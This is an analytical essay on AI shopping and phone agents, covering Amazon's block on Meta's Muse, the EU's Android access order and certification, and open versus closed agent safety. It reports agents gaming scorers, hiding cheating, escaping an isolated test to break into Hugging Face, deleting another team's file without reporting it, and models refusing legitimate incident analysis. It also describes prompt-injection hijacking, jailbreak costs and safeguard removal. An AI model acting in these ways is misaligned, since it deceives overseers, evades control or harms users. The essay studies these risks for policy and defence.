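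Technical barriers are quicker than lawsuits. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to ban automated agents explicitly in their terms, and to use bot-detection software, identity checks at sign-in and limits on how fast an account can place orders. These barriers affect some agents more than others, because a request from Meta's cloud is easier to recognise than one from a customer's browser at home. To catch self-hosted agents, a shop would have to test everyone more strictly, including customers who use screen readers or other software that can look automated.

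### The block on Muse

Less than seven weeks after the ruling, Amazon blocked Muse without going to court, after Meta declined to exclude Amazon's shop from the agent. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that, after Meta's refusal, Muse entered the shop, captured customers' login details and made purchases without disclosing that it was an agent or that Meta ran it. Customers who try to use Muse there now see a pop-up saying that the agent is not authorised. An Amazon spokesman said that such applications should operate openly and "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

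When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot access a user's password or payment details because Meta keeps them in separate secure storage. TechSpot finds that Amazon's charge partly contradicts this, but both accounts can be true. Keeping the password from the model helps if a malicious page tricks the model into disclosing data. But Meta still holds the password, so a break-in at Meta could expose Amazon accounts. An agent that has already signed in can also place a bad order without access to the password.

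Amazon's better complaint is about identity, and Meta's description of its storage does not answer it. If an agent identifies itself, the shop can trace a faulty order, notice when a thief is using a customer's account and ask the agent's maker to fix a fault. But the shop can also block the agent, as Amazon told the court in the Perplexity case that a user-agent string would let it do. Since Amazon's terms also confine agents to public pages, an agent that identifies itself still can't complete a purchase. Amazon therefore penalizes agents for the identification it demands, which gives developers a strong reason to disguise them.

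Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. Its advertising business earned $68.6 billion in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, and TechSpot puts advertising at about a tenth of the company's revenue. An agent looking for the cheapest suitable kettle doesn't need sponsored results. Perplexity made the same point on appeal, accusing Amazon of trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

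The timing suggests that Amazon objects to more than how agents behave. It refused Perplexity before it could have seen how Comet behaved in its shop, and it asked Meta to leave the shop out instead of asking for changes to Muse. In its defence, Amazon has not singled out one competitor. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Amazon had blocked automated visitors from Meta, Google, Perplexity and OpenAI. A retailer might do this out of caution, but it might also do it to protect its advertising from every agent. Amazon probably does worry about security, but little it has done suggests that it would let a safer agent shop.

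### What Google must open on Android

The EU has taken a different approach to phones. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), it has designated certain large companies as gatekeepers because businesses depend on them to reach consumers. A gatekeeper that runs a phone's operating system must let competing services use the same features as its own services do. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, contrasts this with ordinary antitrust cases, which can take a decade to produce a remedy.

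About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone. Google's assistant, Gemini, can operate other apps on these phones, but assistants that users install themselves mostly cannot. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 features, named in the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, to these user-installed assistants. Google may require certification for five of the features.

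| Feature | What a competing assistant will be able to do | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open when the user presses it | No |
| Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its own wake word, even when the screen is off | No |
| Centralised access to apps' data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Make unprompted suggestions, such as showing a flight number during a call | Yes |
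| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Carry out set tasks in apps, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate an app in the background by imitating the user | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| System-level on-device models | Use the AI models already on the phone | No |
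| On-device model implementation | Install and run its own model on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) counts 12 features because it includes integration with Google's own services, which was a separate item in the April draft. The Commission's list puts access to Gmail, Calendar and other Google apps under structured on-device integration.

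Google must provide all this for free, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. The access has to work as well as Gemini's, without extra steps for the user, and Google must share any new functions of these features as soon as its own services get them. Most of the changes are due in Android 18, by 1 August 2027. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

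An assistant needs the user's consent to use any of the features, and also the app developer's consent to use structured integration and stored data. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent, and gives the example of an assistant that buys groceries through a supermarket's app. But the order binds Google, not the supermarket, so Amazon could still reject purchases from an agent that has full access to an Android phone.

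Google strongly opposed the decision. It warned that giving outside apps such deep permissions bypasses hardware safeguards and risks a security catastrophe, according to Android Authority's *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (2026). Apple (2026) also objected to the April draft, arguing that it created unjustifiable risks to privacy and security, including accidental recording by assistants that wait for a wake word. Both companies benefit from keeping control of their phones, but their warnings are plausible, since an assistant that can read messages and operate a banking app could do great damage if a scammer took it over.

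### How certification will work

The certification scheme is the Commission's response to these warnings. Google may set privacy, security and integrity conditions for the five restricted features. These conditions must be objective and treat all applicants alike, and Google may not add commercial requirements. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each applicant should have a decision within four weeks.

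Google and independent organisations can both certify assistants. Wolters Kluwer notes, however, that Google approves those organisations, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. A developer that Google rejects could also complain to the Commission, which would have to open a separate investigation before it could fine Google. Google can challenge the whole decision in the EU's courts.

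The conditions leave much to judgement. An assistant must have advanced reasoning capabilities and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for testing its resilience. Wolters Kluwer objects that the Commission cannot check such conditions the way it could check whether an app has a particular permission. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm to users, but the decision doesn't define how strong that evidence must be.

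The same commentary finds the scheme hard to reconcile with the Commission's March 2025 decision on Apple, which concerned headphones, watches and other devices that connect to an iPhone. The Commission held that a gatekeeper may not decide which competitors benefit, and that it cannot refuse them merely because it doesn't trust them. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Commission may see agents as a greater danger than connected devices. That seems reasonable, because a faulty agent could empty a user's bank account. But the greater danger only justifies having a test for agents, not letting their main competitor run it.

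### Whether an open agent with no company could pass

OpenClaw normally runs on a computer or rented server, so its developers would need to build an Android app to use these features. Without certification, the app could still be woken by voice, see the screen, run its own model and work in the background. It could not operate other apps, search their stored data or change the phone's settings, so it could answer questions about a dentist's appointment, for example, but not move it. Wolters Kluwer observes that the restricted features are nearly the same as those that matter most for competition.

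The published conditions do not require the developer to be a company. A foundation like OpenClaw's could name people to handle security reports, publish test results and sign an official version of the app. It could probably meet the requirement for procedures, though volunteers may struggle to keep up with the paperwork. Large companies might not find it easy either, since few developers in the AI Agent Index had published internal safety test results.

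The choice of model is a bigger difficulty, because a certifier can't assess an agent's reasoning or its resistance to scams without knowing which model it uses, and OpenClaw users can choose almost any. The foundation could submit the harness with a short list of tested models, and the certificate would cover only those combinations. Users who wanted another model would lose the restricted features until someone had tested it.

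A private copy that a user has altered would almost certainly fail certification. Nobody would have tested the changes, and a certificate for the official version wouldn't cover a copy from which the user has deleted the step that requires approval before an email is sent. Users could apply on their own, but few would prepare a security file for an agent only they use. Certification would therefore permit open agents but penalise people who change them.

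The scheme solves one problem that open agents usually pose. The OpenClaw Foundation cannot recall a faulty copy, but Google can withdraw that copy's access to other apps through the phone's operating system. This might reassure a regulator who worries about agents that nobody can stop. But the user would have to accept that a company with a competing assistant could disable the most useful parts of a self-hosted agent.

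### Three possible rules for access

Amazon wants the owner of a service to decide which agents may enter, while Perplexity wants the user to decide. The Android decision suggests a third rule, under which any agent that passes a common test may enter.

| Rule | Security | Competition | Small open projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner decides | Fast response to attacks, but no duty to show evidence | Owners can shut out rivals | Too small to negotiate for entry |
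| The user decides | Depends on how well users judge their agents | Users can switch freely | Easiest entry, with the risk on the user |
| Any certified agent enters | Depends on the quality of the test | Good if the certifier is neutral | Open to organised projects, hard for altered copies |

The best argument for letting the owner decide is speed. A shop under attack can't wait for a certifier or a court, and it knows more than an outsider about what its normal orders look like. Goldman accepts that operators need this power but expects them to claim more of it than they need. ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* lists other tools that website owners might want to forbid, including ad blockers, price trackers and extensions that let people write their own scripts, and warns that screen readers could be affected too. In an article on the Perplexity case,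 EFF adds that if hacking law backed the owner's wishes, a company could criminalize a researcher's test accounts just by sending a letter. An owner's power to block agents is much less dangerous without criminal law behind it, and the Ninth Circuit separated the two in the Perplexity case.

Leaving the choice to users suits small projects best, because a programmer can publish a harness without asking anyone. EFF says fear of the CFAA often comes up when it advises developers, even those who only make tools for others. But users are poor judges of whether an agent will follow a hidden instruction, and they don't bear all the losses when it does. If a scammer takes over thousands of agents, shops have to refund the orders and sellers lose their goods. An agent should therefore need the account holder's permission to enter, but that permission can't always be enough.

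If entry depends on certification, the dispute shifts to what the test should require. A certificate describes an agent as it was when tested, but the agent can change whenever its developer updates the model or the user installs a plug-in. Repeating a demanding test after every update would favour companies with large compliance departments, while a light test would provide little evidence of safety. Requiring certification is easiest to justify where a mistake could do serious harm, as when an agent operates a banking app, and hardest to justify for an agent that only compares prices.

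A combination would work better than any of the three alone. The user could choose any agent for tasks that are easy to undo, and only riskier tasks would require a certificate. The owner could block an agent at once for something it had done, such as hiding its identity or placing fraudulent orders, but would have to give a reason that applied equally to its own agent. Google's obligations already come close to this. They open six features to all assistants, require a test for five others, and allow suspension in emergencies. They mainly lack an appeal to someone Google does not appoint.

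No comparable rule applies to Amazon's shop in the US. Under such a rule, Amazon could require Muse and OpenClaw to identify themselves and could suspend either one after repeated bad orders. But it would have to let well-behaved agents check out, even if their users never saw an advertisement.

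## Whether closed agents are safer than open ones

Google, Apple and Amazon all cite safety when they object to other companies' agents. Closed agents may well be safer against some kinds of harm, but not necessarily all. Someone may deliberately misuse an agent, for instance to break into a company's network. An outsider may hijack an honest user's agent by hiding instructions in an email or a web page. An agent may also exceed its instructions with no attacker involved, for example by deleting a colleague's files to free up space.

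Publishing a model's weights makes deliberate misuse much harder to stop. It has less effect on hijacking and on agents that exceed their instructions, where the harness, the user's settings and the developer's training can matter more. Most published tests compare models rather than complete agents, so they are better evidence about open weights than about open harnesses such as OpenClaw.

### Deliberate misuse

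A closed provider can monitor its model, filter out dangerous requests, suspend users and withdraw a faulty version, while a developer that publishes weights can do none of this for downloaded copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

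The power to suspend accounts is worth more than it may seem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from a security start-up, puts the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds against GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.014)^n

The chance of at least one success is about 7% after five attempts and 51% after 50. A provider that suspends an account after a few suspicious requests can therefore prevent many of the successes, though attackers can open new accounts. If someone runs a model at home, no provider can suspend their access.

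Closed providers differ greatly in how well they use these powers. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four closed models under identical conditions to measure what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for less than $300. A closed model with weak safeguards may offer little protection against a determined attacker, although its provider can still improve the safeguards for every user at once.

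Anthropic keeps these powers when Claude runs in OpenClaw, so for misuse, whether the model is closed or open-weight matters more than which harness people use.

### Safeguards inside open weights

Users can switch off any filter that comes with a downloaded model, so a lasting safeguard has to be part of the weights. But ordinary safety training doesn't last. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites early studies in which researchers undid it in one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Other researchers removed protections from a closed model through its provider's retraining service, but a provider can detect such an attempt and cancel the customer's access.

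Since then, researchers have tried to train models so that later changes won't restore a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues report that developers often describe these defences as surviving thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred steps of retraining. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even a model that withstood thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only a few minutes and cost them tens of dollars.

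Filtering the training data has produced better results, because a model can't be made to recall what it never learned. Several research groups have used it to greatly reduce what a model knows about biological weapons. One group's filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. But an attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss had little effect. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science and worst on general behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Nobody knows how well it can limit hacking ability, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

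Agents pose an extra problem for filtering because they can look things up. A model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper to read. Casper and colleagues point out that experts search the web more effectively than beginners. They suggest the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test on large ones.

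Few developers check how a model behaves after someone has altered it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. Without these tests, a good safety result for the original model may be a poor guide to how its derivatives behave. Toh and Jain describe how people retrain a published model, merge it with others, build it into agents and upload the result, often without the original developer's knowledge. Thousands of the text models in circulation were retrained specifically to disable their safeguards.

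Most of this evidence dates from 2025, but tests of newer models haven't been much more encouraging. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten longer tasks that required working attacks on software and stated no criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, because it left the model's own safeguards in place and a self-hosting user could remove them.

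Later Chinese models are better at hacking and no harder to misuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found in July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The model took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had no active defenders. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that in December UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, matched Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. The article also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

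A well-guarded closed model is clearly safer against misuse than an open-weight model of similar ability. But Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos don't prevent anyone from misusing Kimi in the same way.

### Agents hijacked by hostile content

Hijacking succeeds because a model receives both its user's instructions and the contents of an email as text, and may follow instructions in the email as if the user had given them. For example, a scammer might hide text in an invoice instructing the agent to forward the user's bank statements. The user has done nothing wrong, so checking their identity or suspending their account doesn't help.

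In 2025 CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. The July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 are better for open-weight models.

CAISI placed each model in the same simple harness, with tools for reading and acting on made-up emails, calendars and documents, and hid malicious instructions in this material. It tested four harmful tasks and three hiding places. For each model and each combination of task and hiding place, it chose the best of 31 publicly known attacks on one set of scenarios and measured that attack's success on another, much as a real attacker would practise first. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

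CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of the search than the other open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but fewer than the American closed models. CAISI ran the search five times for each model, using only one harmful task and one place to hide the attack.

The tailored attacks deserve more weight than the known ones. In an earlier experiment with an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI found that new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Claude Code, a current product, shows the same problem. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each without a successful attack, but an outside researcher then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. The 720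 clean runs were good evidence only about the 72 scenarios tested, and showed very little about other attacks.

CAISI tested the American models with their providers' extra safeguards switched on, as ordinary customers would get them, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers with nothing added. This realistically reflects what someone gets by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it without further protection. It doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if a company put a good filter around the open model. CAISI's later tests of Kimi K3 covered only hacking ability, so they don't show this either.

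Closed models are vulnerable too. In a public contest, people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and CAISI reports that every model failed at least once. *FrontierBreach*, published by PromptArmor, a company that sells protection against such attacks, lists successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

Open models from outside China can also be vulnerable to hijacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's hijacking test. Attacks on the American company Nvidia's open-weight model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, had a success rate of 94.3%, apparently counted over as many as 15 attempts. On present evidence, the best closed models resist hijacking better than the open ones, but testers have not yet separated the effect of the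 models from the effect of the filters around them.

### Flaws in OpenClaw and in its plug-ins

A model that never obeys hidden instructions is still unsafe in a faulty harness. In early 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database listed a serious flaw in OpenClaw as CVE-2026-25253. If a user opened a malicious link, OpenClaw could send the attacker the secret token that controlled the agent. The attacker didn't have to deceive the model, so replacing Kimi with Claude would not have helped. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw at the end of January.

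Malicious plug-ins are a separate problem. Also in early 2026, the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection, and identified 341 (about 12%) as malicious. Most belonged to a single campaign that tried to get users to install password-stealing software. The count doesn't show how many people installed these skills, and one criminal can upload hundreds. OpenClaw responded by having uploaded skills scanned for known threats. A scan may miss a skill made up only of plausible written instructions, which can mislead an agent without containing harmful code.

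Repairs depend on where the flaw is.

| Location of the flaw | Example | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | A link exposes the token that controls the agent | The project publishes an update and each user installs it |
| Plug-in | A skill installs software that steals passwords | ClawHub removes the skill and users delete their copies |
| Model | The agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email | The user changes models or adds a filter |
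| User's settings | An agent that only needs to read mail can also send it | The user withdraws the permission |

Closed harnesses have flaws as well. Forkast mentions a serious vulnerability in Langflow, an open framework for building agents. It also mentions PleaseFix, a group of flaws that affected browsers with built-in agents and could let attackers steal a user's identity without a click. But Meta or OpenAI can repair such a flaw for every user at once, whereas old versions of OpenClaw may stay in use for months.

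Anyone can search OpenClaw's code for flaws, and researchers who find one often publish it. Meta's and OpenAI's customers depend on the company to find flaws, and it may fix those in its own cloud service without telling anyone. A long list of known OpenClaw flaws therefore shows that the software had problems, but not that it had more than Muse.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, is the broadest recent comparison of agents that break rules on their own. It measures reward hacking, or fooling the system that scores a task instead of doing the task properly. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary work in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments and repeats each version five times. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still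 using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The test covered 20 models, including four with open weights.

| Model | Weights | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
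| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least often all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) places open-weight models from Nvidia, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI among the worst. But two closed models did worse than any of them, and the best open-weight model cheated less often than at least one version of Gemini 4. Whether a model is closed therefore predicts very little about how often it will cheat.

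Training probably explains more than whether the weights are public. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, although Google keeps all their weights private. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. Publishing weights would not prevent Moonshot from improving as much, though the company might have less money to spend on it.

Faisal gives the margin of error for Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models in these figures may be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private tests to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. It publishes the results for each model and environment, which lets outsiders look for bias, but it keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

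Other studies confirm that closed models cheat, but they are less useful for comparing closed models with open ones. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of ability. Its hacking tests ran five closed models 475 times each. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models didn't always admit to cheating when the researchers asked, and their written reasoning didn't always reveal it. Once, after a setup mistake made a task impossible, a model contacted services outside AISI's systems and set off a security alert.

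Users can't fully prevent cheating by adding a warning to the instructions in an agent's harness. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions, in 1,518 runs. All but one model cheated under the ordinary instructions, and 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. Strict warnings reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four models cheat more.

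A low rate of cheating can also mean that a model wasn't capable enough to find the shortcut. When CAISI reviewed records from 40 older hacking tasks, it found that GPT-5 had looked up a solution online in three cases and o3 in one. It found no such cases for the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but it warned against comparing the models directly. Open models have since become more capable, and GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security company Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

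### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case of agents exceeding their instructions involved closed models. In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a hacking test, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Some agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to search for answers to the test.

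Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible. *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) lists OpenAI's account and an independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems. The agents were part of an internal experiment, not a product like Dots, so the incident isn't evidence about how often customers' agents misbehave. It does show that a company can lose control of its agents even when it fully controls the weights of the model they run on.

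Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to analyse the records of the attack, but they refused because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). The headline overstates the model's role, which the article describes as helping people understand a break-in.

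Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, concludes that closed models are not inherently safer. The incident supports this conclusion for agents that exceed their instructions, but not for misuse. GLM-5.2 rarely refuses security work, which made it useful to Hugging Face but also worried CAISI. A criminal would benefit from this just as much. Closed providers could reduce the burden on defenders by approving security teams in advance, so that they can get help without the model having to infer who is making the request. Hugging Face's experience is a good reason to do this before an emergency.

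### What a fair comparison would need

Outsiders have different information about open and closed agents. They can inspect OpenClaw's code, but nobody collects reports from everyone who runs it. Closed providers have records of almost everything their agents do but publish little. Most developers in the AI Agent Index disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. A count of incidents in the news would therefore mostly measure which incidents people happen to discover.

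Experiments avoid this problem if they change one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes such a method for measuring hijacking. Changing one thing at a time matters a great deal for open models, because an audit of Kimi K3 by Anzen Research found that the provider's filter and the wording of the test could each change a result several-fold. Three comparisons would separate the main causes.

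| Comparison | What stays the same | What the difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Claude Code and in OpenClaw | Model and provider's safeguards | Effect of the harness |
| Kimi through Moonshot's service and self-hosted, both in OpenClaw | Model and harness | Effect of the provider's safeguards |
| Claude and Kimi in OpenClaw, both with the same filters | Harness and filters | Effect of the model |

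Every agent would need the same tasks, tools and permissions, and attackers would need the same time and money to prepare for each one. For the last comparison, Anthropic would have to let the testers switch off its filters. This is realistic, since CAISI has tested versions of American models with the providers' extra safeguards disabled, though only to measure the models' abilities.

The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose that one agent causes harm in a proportion p₁ of runs and another in a proportion p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers need roughly

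n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each agent. For rates of 4% and 8%, n is about 550. Repeating a few scenarios hundreds of times wouldn't be enough, because an agent that fails a scenario once will often fail it again. The testers would need many different scenarios, including long ones in which the agent works for days.

Such an experiment could largely settle the question for hijacking and for agents that exceed their instructions. Misuse is harder to study this way because the result depends on what criminals choose to do. A test can measure the cost of getting harmful help from each model, including the cost of replacing suspended accounts or altering an open model, but not how many people would try or whether they would switch to another model.

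To compare the safety of closed and open agents, researchers would need to know how much harm each kind causes per million tasks in ordinary use. OpenAI and Meta could supply the number of tasks for their own agents, perhaps in confidence to a regulator. Nobody has that number for self-hosted agents. Banks and shops may be in the best position to estimate it, since they deal with both kinds and learn about fraudulent payments and mistaken orders. At present they often can't tell which agent placed an order, or whether an agent placed it.

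## Identity, permission and record-keeping rules that both kinds could follow

Shops could judge commercial and self-hosted agents by the same rules if they could tell which agent placed an order, and for whom. A common technical standard could make this possible by imposing five duties: identify the agent and its principal (the person or organisation it acts for), limit what it may do, keep a reliable record of its actions, let someone withdraw its permission, and report incidents. Engineers already know how to do most of this, and none of it requires a company behind the agent. But a user who can rewrite an agent can remove any safeguard inside it, so a standard for both kinds has to rely mainly on checks outside the agent.

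### Identifying the agent and its principal

Amazon wanted Perplexity's agent to identify itself through its user-agent string, a line of text that any program can copy. A digital signature is much harder to fake. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a four-step method for agents to sign their web requests. The two engineers, from Cloudflare and Google, wrote the draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

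1. Whoever runs the agent creates two linked keys, a private one that makes signatures and a public one that checks them, and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. When the agent contacts a shop, it signs the shop's domain name, the address of its public key, and the times at which the signature starts and expires. It sends the signature with its request.
3. The shop fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
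4. If the signature is valid, the shop can treat the address as the agent's name, and can admit, slow down or block all requests under that name.

A shop can use the signature to recognise an agent it has dealt with before, and the two need no prior arrangement. But a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can move to a new address. Meunier and Major designed the method for honest agents that want websites to recognise them, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests under the standard their draft builds on.

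Signing requests is easier for a company than for an open project. OpenAI can keep one private key on its servers and sign for every customer. The OpenClaw Foundation can't put a private key in its code, because anyone could read it and sign as OpenClaw. Each user would need their own key and web address, or would have to send requests through someone else's signing service.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that lets a shop verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The system builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give one app access to another without sharing a password, and OpenID Connect, which adds the option to log in with a Google or Facebook account.

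The user first signs in to an identity provider such as Google and registers the agent there. A company that sells agents could do this automatically. The agent then carries three tokens, which are small signed files.

| Token | Who vouches for it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The identity provider | Information about the user |
| Agent-ID token | The agent's owner, through its registration | A unique identifier, and optionally the agent's abilities and limitations |
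| Delegation token | The user | References to the other two tokens, what the agent may do and when the permission ends |

The delegation token can also specify where the shop can check whether the user has withdrawn permission and where it should send a record of the purchase. South and colleagues expect self-hosted agents to be able to use the system too, though they mainly have in mind organisations that already manage their staff's identities.

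Without something like the delegation token, services tend to mistake agents for their users. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of existing standards, developers who apply OAuth to agents without changing it can either let the agent reuse the user's own token or give it a permanent key that grants far more access than it needs. In both cases, the service can't later tell whether the person or the agent acted.

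Permission is even harder to trace through longer chains of agents. Suppose a buyer's agent asks a price-comparison agent to find a part, and that agent asks a third one to order it. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that would let every service in the chain trace the permission back to the buyer. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes an extension that would represent such chains in a standard form, but it will help only once identity providers and shops adopt it.

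### Limiting what the agent may do

South and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to buy a plane ticket. They would have the booking service store the user's credit card and enforce an explicit spending limit, which a hijacked agent could not exceed. The user could more simply paste the card details into the agent's instructions and ask it to stay within a budget, but the budget would then depend on the model's obedience, and a hidden instruction on a web page might override it.

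Ordinary software can enforce a limit only if the limit is precise, such as one order, at a named shop, for no more than 100 euros, before midnight. South and colleagues recommend restricting mainly the resources an agent can reach, such as accounts, files and websites. A program can check whether a file is on a list, but it can't easily tell whether an agent is still "drafting a financial report". Few people want to write such rules, so a model could turn the user's ordinary description into precise permissions, which the user would check before they took effect. But the model may mistranslate the description, and the user may not notice. An attacker could also try to trick the model into writing rules that allow too much.

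Asking the user to approve every step works poorly because people who see too many prompts from an agent learn to click "allow" without reading. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, compares this problem to a known attack in which criminals send someone repeated sign-in requests until the person approves one to make them stop. One remedy under development is for the user to approve a plan for the whole task in advance.

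The same post criticises a common setup, familiar to OpenClaw users, in which an agent runs on a personal computer under the user's own account. The agent can then do everything the user can, and the computer's records attribute its actions to the user. A sandbox or a locked-down harness would reduce the damage the agent could do by mistake, but on a home computer the person who sets these limits can also remove them.

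### Keeping a reliable record

A log of an agent's actions is poor evidence if its owner can rewrite it unnoticed. The usual defence is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes at all. In a tamper-evident log, each fingerprint depends on the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. If someone changes the third of ten entries, the last eight fingerprints no longer match. But the log's owner could recalculate all eight to produce a false log that looks consistent. To prevent this, the agent has to deposit its latest fingerprint with someone else from time to time, for example with the payment firm at each purchase. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the entries, but the payment firm can use it later to confirm that they haven't changed.

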